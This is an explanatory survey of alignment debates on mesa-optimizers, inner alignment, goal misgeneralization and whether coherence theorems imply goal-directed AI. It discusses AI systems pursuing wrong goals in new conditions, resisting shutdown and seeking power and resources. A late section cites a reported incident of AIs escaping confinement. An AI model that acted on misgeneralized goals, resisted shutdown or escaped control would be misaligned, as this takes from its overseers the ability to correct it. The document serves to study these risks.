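# Goal-directed behavior as an alternative to the mesa-optimizer definition, 2019 to 2020

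## The 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer and why some wanted a looser one

Inner alignment is the AI safety problem of making the goal that a trained model pursues match the criterion by which training selected the model. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) named the problem but stated it only for mesa-optimizers, which are trained models that search over options for those scoring well on an objective stored inside the model. Within months, other writers and one of the paper's five authors came to think this was too narrow. They argued that a model might pursue the wrong goal without containing any search or stored objective. The dispute took place mostly on two linked discussion sites, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, and concerned whether to describe the danger by what happens inside a system or by what its behavior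 aims at.

### Training as selection

To train a neural network, programmers choose an objective function, such as an error to reduce or a reward to collect, and a learning algorithm adjusts the network's parameters step by step to improve the score. Hubinger and colleagues call the learning algorithm the base optimizer and the objective function the base objective. In reinforcement learning, where a model acts in an environment and receives rewards, the base objective is generally the expected total reward.

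Training selects models by their behavior on the training data. Two models that act identically on every training example get the same score, even if they work differently inside. Which one training produces depends on the learning algorithm's inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some kinds of solution, such as simpler ones, over others that fit the data equally well. Every trained model has a purpose in the sense that training shaped it for something, but that doesn't mean it has a goal of its own.

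### The definition, clause by clause

Under the 2019 definition, an optimizer is a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system".

The system has to search through candidates itself while it runs. These candidates can be outputs, plans, policies or strategies. A table that stores one answer for each input has no candidates to search, and Hubinger and colleagues explicitly exclude such models. The system also has to score the candidates and favor those with high scores. A program that lists ten chess moves and always plays the tenth doesn't qualify, because it never scores them. Finally, the scoring criterion has to be represented explicitly inside the system.

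Barnett (2019), in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, took the word "explicitly" in the definition to mean that someone could easily extract the objective. A commenter asked him whether an objective spread across a network's connection weights would count, and on his reading it would not. If such objectives do count, many more systems are optimizers than Barnett's reading allows.

Gradient descent, the usual learning algorithm for neural networks, meets the definition of an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings with low training loss. A planning algorithm also meets it. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer found by another optimizer, which happens when a learning algorithm searches for a model that scores well and finds one that runs its own search. The term refers to the whole network, not to a small agent inside it. "Mesa" was meant to be Greek for "below", the opposite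 of "meta", though Mikulik, a co-author of the paper, later admitted that the Greek does not really work. Hubinger and colleagues point to TreeQN, a network that plans by tree search over its own internal representation of the environment. TreeQN's designers built in the search, whereas the paper is about networks that might learn something similar without anyone intending it.

A mesa-optimizer's mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among its options. It is whatever objective happened to produce good scores in training, not one that programmers wrote. In the paper's terms, inner alignment means closing the gap between the mesa-objective and the base objective, and outer alignment means closing the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted.

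In the paper's toy example, an agent in a maze gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" lead to the same behavior. In new mazes with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the doors, fail to do anything sensible, or navigate skilfully to the red objects every time. In the last case, its abilities have carried over to the new mazes but its objective has not. Hubinger and colleagues call such a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned. But a network could go wrong in the same way without searching, through a learned habit of moving toward red, and the definition would exclude it.

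### Why define it by mechanism

Hubinger and colleagues insist that whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs, not on its input-output behavior. In their example, a bottle cap causes water to stay in the bottle, "but it is not optimizing for that outcome", because it runs no optimization algorithm. The optimizer is the person who searched through possible tools for one that would hold water.

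The bottle cap example comes from Filan's 2018 post *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, though Filan credits the researcher Abram Demski with much or all of it. Filan was arguing against definitions on which a system optimizes some quantity to the extent that the quantity is much higher than it would be if the system were absent or did something random. By that standard, the cap optimizes for water in the bottle. Filan conceded that a defender could exclude the cap because "rigid object of a certain shape" is a simpler description of it, so he added the example of his liver, which is complicated. Without it he could not live or work, and his bank balance would be much lower, but it would still be wrong to say that his liver optimizes his bank balance. He wanted a definition that someone could apply by reading a program's source code, because one purpose of a definition is to identify dangerous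 optimizers without running them. In a later review of the post, he wrote that, to the best of his knowledge, nobody had developed such a definition.

One reader replied to Filan by imagining a superintelligent bottle cap with manufacturing arms, dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would keep the water in under a far wider range of circumstances than an ordinary cap, including when people tried hard to remove it. This comparison distinguishes the two caps without examining their internal workings, and it contains an early form of the idea behind the later behavioral definitions.

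The 2019 paper also defines a system's "behavioral objective" as the one its behavior appears to optimize, or more exactly the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning (a method for inferring a reward function from behavior) would recover. But everything has a behavioral objective in this sense. Even a brick perfectly maximizes the function that equals 1 if the brick does what it in fact does and 0 otherwise. Knowing this isn't useful, so a definition of goals based on behavior has to exclude such objectives. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, had made a related point in December 2018, arguing that a system whose choices maximize some utility function need not be goal-directed.

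Hubinger gave a further reason in a 2021 interview with Filan on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. He wanted to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. Behavior in training is not enough to answer this, because a model with an internal objective and a model made of heuristics may behave identically during training and differ only afterwards. Inductive biases determine which of the two training produces, and they act on the internals. To estimate whether gradient descent favors optimizers, one therefore has to know what an optimizer looks like inside, including how simple it is. Filan objected that gradient descent mostly selects on behavior and that researchers know very little about the internals of networks. Hubinger agreed with both points but said the behavioral approach always runs into this problem of telling the two kinds of model apart.

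The argument is a good reason to look inside models, but a weaker reason to look for search in particular. In the maze, a reflex toward red things and a reflex toward door-shaped things would also be indistinguishable in training and lead to different behavior later, with no search in either. Mikulik offered a more modest defense. He wrote that describing almost any system as an agent with an objective is a leaky abstraction, but that a claim about mechanism at least helps you predict where the description will fail, namely where the system's evaluation of outcomes isn't properly connected to the rest of it. Saying only that a system looks as if it optimizes for X doesn't help you predict this.

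### Two claims in one term

In the discussion under Barnett's post, Mikulik separated two claims and regretted that the term "mesa-optimizer" had conflated them. The first, which he called Optimisers, is that trained agents are well described as optimizers. The second, which he called Mesa≠Base, is that the agents' own goals in general differ from the reward that selected them, however the agents are best described. He was happy to drop Optimisers but regarded Mesa≠Base as the main point of the work.

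They rest on different arguments. For Optimisers, Hubinger and colleagues offer a small model. Suppose an environment comes in *N* variants, each needing a completely different policy, and suppose training has *P* bits of optimization power to spend, where one bit cuts the set of remaining options in half. Training can spend those bits on tuning the model's responses in advance, and then has to spread them over all *N* variants. Or it can pay a price *f*(*x*) to build a model that supplies *x* bits of its own, by search, in whichever variant turns up. Each variant then receives the sum of the two contributions, and the best amount of search is

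$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right].$$

An extra bit of search is worthwhile if it takes fewer than *N* bits of training, where *N* is the number of variants in the environment. More varied environments therefore favor search more strongly. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. They expected many models of their day, which used far more computation in training than in operation, to rely mostly on tuned heuristics.

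Mesa≠Base requires only that many objectives fit the same training data, as "door" and "red thing" do, so that success in training does not determine what a model will pursue elsewhere. Mikulik thought that any view on which goals are meaningful would allow a distinction between a system's goal and the criterion that selected the system.

The paper left room for this separation. In a footnote, Hubinger and colleagues write that their ultimate worry is optimization toward some coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure for its objectives to be coherent, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this. Two months later, a short post by coauthor Joar Skalse, *Two senses of "optimizer"*, gave a counterexample in each direction. A program that solves linear programming problems runs an optimization algorithm but does not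 push the world in any particular direction. A simple reinforcement learning agent that works from a table comes to push its environment steadily in one direction, with no internal optimization algorithm. Skalse suggested calling systems that push their environment in this way "consequentialist" or "goal-directed".

Shah, commenting on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, described three cases, from the most general to the most specific. In the first, a model generalizes in some arbitrary bad way. This is malign generalization, a term Barnett used for an outcome in new conditions so bad that outright failure would be preferable. In the second, the model goes wrong in a way that makes it sensible to call it goal-directed, with a goal other than the base objective. In the third, the model contains an explicit search algorithm, world model and utility function. Shah thought that most readers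 of the 2019 paper came away worrying about the third case, and he wanted them to test their proposed solutions against the second. Mikulik replied that he usually meant the second case himself when he said "mesa-optimiser", though strictly this was "sinful".

He would not go as far as malign generalization, which makes no reference to goals. He suspected that solutions would come from an opinionated view of how agents are built, and that goals would be part of that view.

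### The intentional stance

The obvious alternative to defining a goal as an objective written down inside the model came from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the intentional stance. Taking this stance toward a thing means predicting what it will do by treating it as having beliefs and goals, whatever its mechanism. People do this with chess programs when they work out which move would help the program win and expect it to play that move, without knowing its code.

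In the maze example, the stance treats the agent as pursuing red things, because that assumption predicts where the agent will go once the doors are blue, while assuming that it pursues doors does not. The base objective was doors, so Mesa≠Base follows without any reference to search. One participant in the discussion under Barnett's post proposed redefining "mesa-optimizer" along these lines.

The drawback is that whether a system qualifies may depend on who is observing it. Filan had already complained in 2018 about definitions that count something as an optimizer if one cannot usefully predict it mechanically but can predict it by assuming that it pursues an objective. Under such a definition, the system is no longer an optimizer to someone with its source code and enough computing power. Barnett himself distinguished modeling a thing as an optimizer because we know that it searches from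 doing so because we have no better model. A defender of the stance can reply that whether the prediction "it will go to the red things" comes true in new mazes is a fact about the agent, whatever else the observer knows. That reply seems right, but it leaves open how many new mazes the prediction has to hold in, and how different they have to be. Mikulik's separate reservation was that there is more to goals than a stance an observer takes, because people also study how goals work in the brain and experience their own directly.

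### What hangs on the choice

The choice of definition affects what safety researchers would build. If dangerous models carry an explicit objective, researchers have something definite to look for. Hubinger and colleagues hoped that interpretability research, which aims to make the internals of networks understandable to people, would provide a way to tell whether a system is optimizing and what for. Researchers could then check the mesa-objective before deploying the model. A commenter who believed that all the most worrying models do search in some sense added that, if so, researchers might be able to split models into separate pieces, through the architecture or with transparency tools.

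Shah replied in the same thread that this plan would not work for systems that are risky without being mesa-optimizers in the paper's sense. Barnett, who also held that humans do not fit the definition, agreed that without a clean internal objective the technique becomes much harder and perhaps less promising than other approaches. If the tool searches a network for an explicit objective and finds none, that result is reassuring only under the narrow definition. Under the looser one, the network may still head for the red things, so the assurance would have to come from somewhere else, such as its behavior across many unfamiliar conditions or an account of goals that are not stored functions.

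### The main texts in order

Shah's posts on goal-directedness came before the mesa-optimization paper and were not replies to it.

- December 2018: Shah's posts on what goal-directed behavior is, and on what coherence theorems fail to prove about it.
- 7 January 2019: Shah (2019), in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, on doing without goal-directed systems.
- June 2019: *Risks from Learned Optimization*, with the definition of a mesa-optimizer.
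- August 2019: Skalse's post on the two senses of "optimizer".
- December 2019: Barnett's post on whether the term is too narrow, and the exchange with Shah and Mikulik beneath it.
- 12 January 2020: Barnett's follow-up, *Malign generalization without internal search*.
- June 2020: Adam Shimi's case for defining goal-directedness by behavior alone.
- September 2020: Richard Ngo's account of goal-directedness as a way of thinking that comes in degrees.

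## The twitching robot: what coherence theorems do not prove

Six months before the mesa-optimization paper appeared, Shah tried to define goal-directed behavior and disputed a popular mathematical argument that advanced AI must be goal-directed. The easiest way to define goals by behavior is to say that a system has a goal whenever its choices maximize some utility function. Shah's argument matters for the later dispute because it rules out this definition, which even a robot that only twitches would meet.

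### Predicting a system by its goal

Shah's informal account, *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* (2018), compares two programs that play tic-tac-toe. One takes the board and the rules and runs minimax, a search that assumes the opponent will always make the best reply. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. Both play the same moves. If the rules change so that whoever gets three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, but the table program keeps making its old moves and loses to almost anyone.

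On Shah's account, a system is goal-directed if there is some goal that lets you predict its behavior in new circumstances by working out what would best achieve that goal. People already reason this way when they worry that an AI will resist being switched off. They haven't seen the AI in that situation, but they predict that a machine built to fetch coffee will resist because it can't fetch coffee once it is off.

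Shah thought that a search over actions usually goes with goal-directedness but is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. It isn't necessary because humans often pursue goals, though in his view the brain has no built-in goal that it uses to choose actions. It isn't sufficient because an agent might search through its available actions for one whose name starts with the letter "A". A commenter objected that this second example depends on labels, and that a definition could forbid criteria based on what actions are called. That seems a fair answer to the second example, but it doesn't address the human one.

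Shah himself pointed out a gap in the account. He did not know how to draw a theoretical line between "human well-being", which should count as a goal, and "follow this particular policy", which should not. Without that line, you could say that the lookup table has the goal of playing the moves in the table, and its behavior under the new rules would then be perfectly predictable from its goal.

He also worried that people talk about goals mainly when they don't understand a system, as when they explained rain and wind by the wishes of gods. For example, "it is trying to win" is a decent model of OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, if you know nothing else about it. Once you know that it learned by playing against itself, you can also predict that it will cope badly with tricks that never came up in training, such as opponents who turn invisible by standing still. If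 "it pursues a goal" is only our default model for anything that does interesting things, we should not trust that model in extreme situations. The worry about misspecified goals is much stronger if goal-based predictions turn out to be accurate in new situations, because that accuracy is a fact about the system.

Shah treated gathering power and resources as a likely consequence of pursuing a long-term goal, since power helps with almost any goal. He did not include it in his definition.

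### From consistent choices to dangerous AI

Suppose a man will pay a penny to swap an apple for a cherry, another penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. A trader can offer him all three swaps in turn, leaving him with the apple he started with and three cents less. Decision theorists call this a money pump. Arguments like this aim to show that an agent whose preferences break certain rules will follow a dominated strategy, meaning that some other strategy never does worse and certainly does better in at least one situation.

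The rules come from coherence theorems, which say that choices obeying certain consistency conditions can be represented as expected utility maximization. The best known is due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns choices between lotteries, such as a 50% chance of *A*, a 20% chance of *B* and a 30% chance of *C*. Its axioms are:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
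- Transitivity: an agent that prefers *L* to *M* and *M* to *N* prefers *L* to *N*.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks *M* between *L* and *N*, some mixture of *L* and *N* is exactly as good as *M*.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change which one the agent prefers.

If an agent's preferences satisfy all four, there is a utility function *u* such that the agent weakly prefers a lottery with probabilities *p* to one with probabilities *q* exactly when

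$$\sum_i p_i\,u(x_i) \;\ge\; \sum_i q_i\,u(x_i),$$

where the *x* are the possible outcomes.

In a later comment, Shah described the theorem as a way of compressing a description. Listing an agent's choice between every pair of *N* outcomes takes *N*(*N* − 1)/2 entries, or 45 for ten outcomes. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the ten is enough. Adding lotteries over the outcomes makes the number of options infinite, but ten numbers still suffice to describe an agent that satisfies the axioms. The theorem allows any numbers, so any of the outcomes can get a high one.

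The argument that Shah attacked runs as follows:

1. An agent that cannot be represented as an expected utility maximizer follows dominated strategies, so others can exploit it.
2. An agent much smarter than us would notice any such flaw that we could notice, and would fix it if that were worth the trouble.
3. So advanced AI will look to us like an expected utility maximizer.
4. Expected utility maximizers are dangerous if their utility function is even slightly wrong, because they resist shutdown and gather resources.

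Shah took this argument from the writings and talks of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk. Readers disagreed about whether Yudkowsky had ever meant to make it. Shah replied that many people came away believing it, and that this was reason enough to correct it. In 2018 he did not dispute the first three steps but rejected the fourth.

### A utility function for any behavior

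His central move, in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), is a recipe that turns any policy into a utility function. Write *h* for the history of observations and actions so far, *a* for the next action, and π for the policy. Then let

$$U(h,a)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a=\pi(h)\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The agent earns 1 every time it does what its policy prescribes and 0 every time it does anything else.

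A robot acts twice, and each time it either twitches (T) or reaches for a cup (R). One policy is to twitch at both steps, and another is to twitch first and then reach. Both policies ignore what happened before. Each has its own utility function, and the four possible runs score as follows.

| What the robot does | Total utility, function built from "always twitch" | Total utility, function built from "twitch, then reach" |
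| --- | --- | --- |
| T, T | 2 | 1 |
| T, R | 1 | 2 |
| R, T | 1 | 0 |
| R, R | 0 | 1 |

The first function gives a score of 2 only for twitching twice, and the second only for twitching and then reaching. A utility function can be built the same way even for a policy whose action for each possible history was chosen by rolling dice. So "its behavior maximizes some utility function" is true of every system. The brick in the 2019 paper has a behavioral objective for the same reason.

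A commenter who had co-written an earlier paper with a similar construction pointed out that the recipe needs a repair when episodes can end. Suppose the policy prescribes pressing a button that ends the episode after one step. An agent that presses it earns 1 in total. An agent that does not press it earns 0 for that step, but the episode continues, and the policy also prescribes actions for histories in which nobody pressed the button. If the agent follows those prescriptions for five steps, it earns 5, so the utility function built from the policy would favor disobeying the policy.

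The repair is to make *U* 1 only if the current action and every earlier action in the history are the prescribed ones, so an agent that deviates earns 0 at every later step. With this change, pressing the button earns 1, and leaving it alone earns 0 however long the episode lasts. Shah replied that he had been assuming episodes that never end. In that case both versions of *U* work, because the policy earns 1 at every step, which is the maximum.

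The construction contains no probabilities, while the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is mostly about them. Shah later turned this into what may be the clearest version of his point. If advanced AI is dangerous, it should also be dangerous in a deterministic universe that it can predict perfectly. That universe has no gambles, and nearly all that remains of the axioms is transitivity, which requires an agent that chooses *A* over *B* and *B* over *C* to choose *A* over *C*. It would be very strange if you could deduce from this that an AI would take over the world.

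### Twitching and wanting to twitch

Shah gave three examples of agents that maximize expected utility under his construction but are not goal-directed in his informal sense: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that picks actions starting with "A", and an agent that follows a randomly generated policy. Nobody can exploit them either. A money pump works by offering an agent something it wants, and the twitching robot doesn't seem to want anything.

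One reader wondered whether the robot might be dangerous after all. If it were trying to maximize the probability of twitching in the future, it would have a reason to avoid breaking down, and perhaps to take control of resources. Shah agreed about that agent but said his robot was different because it was a random number generator wired to motors. It does nothing to prevent itself from breaking, and if it breaks, it stops. A utility function constructed from its behavior would assign the highest utility to breaking at exactly the moment it broke.

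The two machines might look the same for years if left alone in a room, but they would act differently when somebody came to dismantle them. The tic-tac-toe programs showed the same kind of difference after the rule change. You can't detect it by asking whether the behavior so far maximized something.

Shah imagined a twitching robot that contains an extremely accurate model of the world, including how to bring about various outcomes, but whose model has no influence on its motors. This was a reply to the objection that a twitching robot isn't intelligent, while the argument was about superintelligent systems. Anyone who says that even this robot isn't intelligent, because an intelligent thing acts on what it knows, has included goals in the definition of intelligence. It is then an open question whether people should build systems that are intelligent in that sense, or something else that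 is just as useful.

Shah fully agreed that nobody would build the twitching superintelligence, but pointed out that this is an empirical claim about the people who build AI and does not follow from the theorem. The commenter who had noticed the problem with the button argued from physics that a policy with an independent random action for every history would need a lookup table bigger than the universe, so real agents have to be more regular than that. The table would be that large, but an agent could instead choose its actions with a random number generator that fits on a chip.

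The fourth step also relies on the claim that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. This is often false for utility functions that assign a 1 or a 0 to whole histories. If the only mistake is assigning a 1 to one history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe, the worst result is a sore toe. The function leads to catastrophe only if it is wrong about something high-level that the agent then pursues across many situations, which means the agent has a wrong goal.

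Shah conceded that he would expect goal-directed behavior most of the time from a system known to maximize a utility function that it explicitly represents. Such a function has to be fairly simple, and he thought that simple functions are especially likely to produce goal-directed behavior. This gives the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues an advantage, because it excludes the twitching robot by requiring a stored objective. Anyone who drops that requirement has to find another way to exclude the robot.

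### Snapshots and histories

Several readers thought the construction was a cheat. Discussions of coherence are usually about preferences over states of the world, such as which fruit you are holding, rather than over which action you took after which history.

If the man in the fruit market attaches one fixed value to each fruit, he is inconsistent, because no three numbers make a cherry worth more than an apple, a banana worth more than a cherry and an apple worth more than a banana. But if his utility function covers whole histories, he may just like going around the circle enough to pay three cents for it. One commenter wrote down a function of this kind for an agent that cycles through states *A*, *B* and *C*. It ranks *B* highest at times 1, 4, 7 and so on, *C* highest at times 2, 5, 8 and so on, and *A* highest at the remaining times.

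Restricting utility to snapshots of the world also prevents twitching from being better than every alternative. Suppose the robot's arm can be on the left or on the right, it can move or stay put at each step, and twitching means switching sides every time. Each step's utility depends only on where the arm is, and the total is the sum over all steps. If one side is worth more, the best policy is to put the arm there and leave it. If both sides are worth the same, twitching ties with every other policy. Shah's construction can easily make twitching the single best policy because it defines utility over histories.

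Shah replied that the theorem works for any set of outcomes, so choosing snapshots is an additional assumption that needs a reason. Snapshots also leave out things people care about. For example, a snapshot of the world today may not show whether someone kept a promise.

He also doubted that snapshots would be enough, because a complete snapshot of the world includes the clock on the wall. "Arm on the left at noon" and "arm on the right one second later" are then different states, and you can value them in a way that makes twitching optimal again. To exclude this, the states have to include only the features that humans care about, and the theorem doesn't supply a list of those features.

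The philosopher James Dreier had made much the same point in *Rational Preference*, a paper that Shah later found and recommended as a more thorough version of his own post. Suppose a woman chooses *X* over *Y* on one occasion, *Y* over *Z* on another and *Z* over *X* on a third. These choices don't prove that her preferences are intransitive, because the *Y* she turned down and the *Y* she later chose were available at different times and may have differed in other ways. Dreier proposed asking her whether she was distinguishing them.

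Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, examined the repair in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (February 2019). He considered preferences over both states and histories and broadly sided with Shah, though he thought the issue was more complicated than Shah had made it. One answer to both of them is that you can restart a program, unlike Dreier's chooser, from the same saved state and find out what it would have done under other conditions. In a later discussion, Shah accepted that expected utility maximization is not an empty claim if you know a system's full counterfactual behavior. He didn't think this changed the conclusion much, because you would still need assumptions about the world, or about which utility functions are likely, before you could infer any danger.

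### What follows and what does not

Shah established that coherent choices do not imply that a system is goal-directed. He neither showed nor claimed to show that advanced AI will lack goals. Looking back a year later, he wrote that arguments for AI risk may well be right but rest on intuitions, not theorems.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on mathematical theories of AI agents, reviewed the post when LessWrong's users were selecting the best posts of 2018. Kosoy accepted the central argument but thought that Shah had misread Yudkowsky. On Kosoy's reading, Yudkowsky assumes that an agent has goals and concludes that expected utility maximization is the right mathematical model for it. Shah agreed with this version, since he also thought that the theorems describe how a goal-directed agent should reason. But because this version assumes that the agent has goals, the argument cannot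 be evidence that the agent has them.

Kosoy and Shah disagreed more about what to do. Kosoy held that protecting the world from other people's unaligned AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that being able to produce such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah offered Google Maps as a counterexample, since it plans useful routes without trying to acquire anything. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works inside a model that its makers gave it, whereas a generally intelligent system has to build its own model of the world, and any sufficiently good model implies that resources are useful. Kosoy also didn't think it would help to have a human carry out the plans, because a person who blindly follows a plan without understanding it is just an extension of the AI.

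I think Kosoy is right that Google Maps is too limited to show much.

A system can know that resources would be useful without pursuing them, as the robot with the disconnected world model illustrates.

Each proof that certain agents seek resources has an extra premise that excludes the twitching robot. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016), Benson-Tilsen and Soares assume that additional resources let the agent reach strictly higher utility. A robot whose utility function rewards only its own random twitches gains nothing from more resources. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, instead drew the reward for each state at random and proved that if an agent values the distant future almost as much as the present, the best policies tend to head for parts of the environment from which the agent can reach more final states. Twitching is still optimal for some reward functions,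 but not for most. Programmers don't draw reward functions at random, and Turner acknowledged that this leaves room for an objection, though he thought it didn't matter much.

### Will people build goal-directed agents?

If the theorem doesn't settle whether AI will have goals, the answer may depend on the people who build it. In *Will humans build goal-directed agents?* (January 2019), Shah concluded that by default humans probably would build them, though he found none of the several reasons he considered decisive.

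The most obvious argument for goal-directed AI is that people have goals and want AI to help achieve them. Shah replied that this requires only the human and the AI together to be directed at a goal. A person could decide each morning what the system should do, and the system could plan only for that day. He did not claim this would be safe, since a day of very powerful optimization could do a lot of damage. He also conceded that if the AI is much smarter than the person, it makes sense to let it make most of the decisions.

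A second reason is that pursuing a goal can lead to methods no human would have thought of, such as the 37th move DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol. Shah thought this was a good argument, though he wanted people to look for alternatives, such as systems that stay uncertain about the goal and ask about it.

The reinforcement learning agents of 2019 mostly repeated what had worked before and failed outside their training conditions. This differs from the goal-directed behavior that the mathematics of reinforcement learning seems to suggest, which describes an agent that maximizes reward over all future time. The agents also trained in episodes, so Shah expected that any goals they had would extend only to the end of the episode. Training an AI to be a chief executive this way would require many episodes, each lasting a full career.

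A commenter questioned the point about episodes, arguing that training searches over parameters and doesn't choose the model's algorithm directly, so the resulting model might be a mesa-optimizer that also cares about later episodes. Shah answered that it wasn't clear that deep reinforcement learning would produce a mesa-optimizer. He added that if it did, a mesa-optimizer that spent the current episode making money for later episodes would earn no reward in training, and training would select against it. This argument holds only if caring about the future lowers the model's reward during training. A model that cares about later episodes but finds nothing useful to do for them in the current one would score just as well as a model that doesn't care.

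Shah gave little weight to the fact that humans and some animals are both intelligent and goal-directed, because evolution produced all of them and engineers can use other methods. He was also unimpressed by the suggestion that goals make a system more predictable, as when you can predict that Magnus Carlsen will beat you at chess without predicting his moves. Such predictability has little value if pursuing a goal tends to end in catastrophe.

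By the time of his exchange with Kosoy, Shah thought deep reinforcement learning was more likely to lead to very capable AI than he had thought when he wrote the posts. This made him think powerful systems were more likely to be goal-directed, though he still didn't think it was clear that they would be.

### Whether coherence exerts a pressure

Shah had shown that coherence does not logically entail having goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that coherence still makes goals more likely. She starts from the claim that a system's coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has, not on whether an observer can rationalize its behavior.

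If the man with the fruit wants fruit and money, going around in circles loses him pennies he would rather keep, so he has a reason to change, even though an observer can say that he enjoys the circles. When he revises his preferences, his behavior will often change too. So if a system is moving toward expected utility maximization, you can predict something about its future behavior, though only with some probability. Grace agreed that a system could in principle be coherent without looking goal-directed.

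*What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), a summary page from AI Impacts, which also published Grace's essay, is more guarded. According to the page, advanced AI need not be coherent or goal-directed, but there is some pressure toward coherence and, arguably, toward goal-directedness if the AI is minimally goal-directed to begin with.

Ngo replied to Grace that a probabilistic version of the argument still doesn't explain what it means for a real system to be a coherent maximizer. Grace appeals to internal preferences, but she describes a preference as a tendency to bring about some outcomes rather than others across a range of circumstances, which is again a description of behavior. Shah replied that the argument works if you assume that the system cares about things and that these things are probably simple, but that this assumes goal-directedness from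 the start. On balance he thought the assumption was right, though he found it less obvious than others did and could imagine a superintelligent expert system for which it was false. Fernandez (2019), in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, had also accepted Shah's logic, but looked for a link to goals in how well a utility function predicts behavior.

Grace's argument seems sound for systems that already want something, and irrelevant to the twitching robot, which has no preferences to revise. It doesn't show how strong the pressure is. A commenter under Shah's original post had suggested a strong version, in which the goal-directed part of a system would tend to purge the rest. Shah thought this was plausible but said a proof would need assumptions about the rest of the system.

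Chess programs are an awkward case for the strong version. They seem about as goal-directed as anything, yet they became superhuman without ever trying to shut down other programs on the computer to free up memory. One commenter described how a learning program might end up shutting them down anyway. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system sometimes kills other programs to make room. A program in the style of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, might find that searching very widely early in a game leads to better evaluations later, because the wide search fills the memory and triggers the killing. In this thought experiment, the harm comes from a learned search habit, and the program has no goal that concerns other programs and no representation of them.

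### An attack on the theorems themselves

All of this assumes that incoherent agents follow dominated strategies. Thornley (2023) argued in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem proves this. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem shows that preferences satisfying the axioms have a utility representation, but not that an agent who violates the axioms will lose anything. Showing that requires separate money-pump arguments, and the one for completeness fails if the agent chooses sensibly.

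Suppose an agent has *A* and prefers it to *A*⁻, which is the same thing minus a dollar. A third option, *B*, is so different that the agent has no preference between it and either of the others. This lack of preference can't be ordinary indifference, because an agent indifferent between *B* and *A* and between *B* and *A*⁻ would have to consider *A* and *A*⁻ equally good. A trader offers *B* for *A*, and then *A*⁻ for *B*. The agent has no objection to either trade, and ends up with *A*⁻, a dollar less than it started with.

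But the agent can avoid this by never choosing something worse than an option it previously turned down. It gave up *A* when it took *B*, so it refuses *A*⁻. It loses nothing, and its preferences are still incomplete, so no single utility function over *A*, *A*⁻ and *B* represents them.

One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* answered that the title is wrong, and that Thornley would need a more compelling case against completeness and against other ways of showing that incomplete preferences lead to losses. Even if that reply succeeds, it restores only the first step of the argument Shah attacked and leaves the gap at the fourth. Thornley's agent chooses based on what it turned down earlier, so its behavior depends on its history, and Shah's construction provides a utility function over histories that it maximizes. The claim that an unexploitable agent maximizes expected utility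 is therefore disputed at best when utility is defined over the three options, and true of everything when utility is defined over histories.

### Reinforcement learning as the missing premise

The argument resumed in 2026, when a commenter on Shah's post objected that Shah had missed how the original argument worked. The commenter said that reward in almost any reinforcement learning environment depends on later outcomes, so training penalizes strategies that run in circles, just as evolution did in animals. An agent could in theory have an overriding preference for histories full of circular trades, but training would eliminate it. As evidence, the commenter cited an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, in which AIs had hacked their way out of confinement, and argued that AIs with arbitrary preferences about each local decision would have been too incoherent to do that.

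The person replying split the case for danger into two parts. The first is a reason to think that the agent cares about outcomes. The second is the claim that a highly competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek power and resources. Shah's point was that the case needs both. According to the reply, the commenter's claim about reinforcement learning is a good candidate for the first part, especially now that companies train models by rewarding answers that a program can check. But that claim is about training and isn't part of the theorem. The person replying expected future powerful AIs to care almost exclusively about outcomes, and still thought it important for alignment research that no theorem guarantees this.

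The reply seems right, and it leaves the first commenter with a better argument than the one from coherence. Training would certainly eliminate the twitching robot, because it would score terribly at almost any task. But training does much less to distinguish between systems that score well. For example, the lookup table and the minimax program would earn the same reward under the original rules of tic-tac-toe.

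## The key-seeking network: a wrong goal without internal search

The tic-tac-toe table and the minimax program play equally well until the rules change, and then the table loses, which is a harmless failure. In *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, Barnett described a small neural network that collects keys. Like the table, it does no searching, but in new conditions it keeps competently pursuing the wrong goal. Barnett used this example to argue that inner alignment can fail without a mesa-optimizer.

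### Chests and keys

Barnett had invented the game in an earlier post, a few days after Hubinger suggested that someone create a mesa-optimizer to study it. An agent moves around a maze-like grid in which some squares hold keys and others hold chests. It picks up a key by stepping on it and can carry any number, but keys earn no reward by themselves. If it steps on a chest while carrying a key, the chest opens, the key and chest are used up, and the agent earns a reward. Any key opens any chest. Stepping on a chest without a key does nothing, and chests don't block the way.

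In the training mazes, chests are plentiful and keys are scarce. Barnett hoped that an agent trained there would learn to collect as many keys as possible, which is simpler than the real task. It would have little need to look for chests, because it would nearly always run into one on the way to the next key. He would then put the agent in mazes with many keys and few chests.

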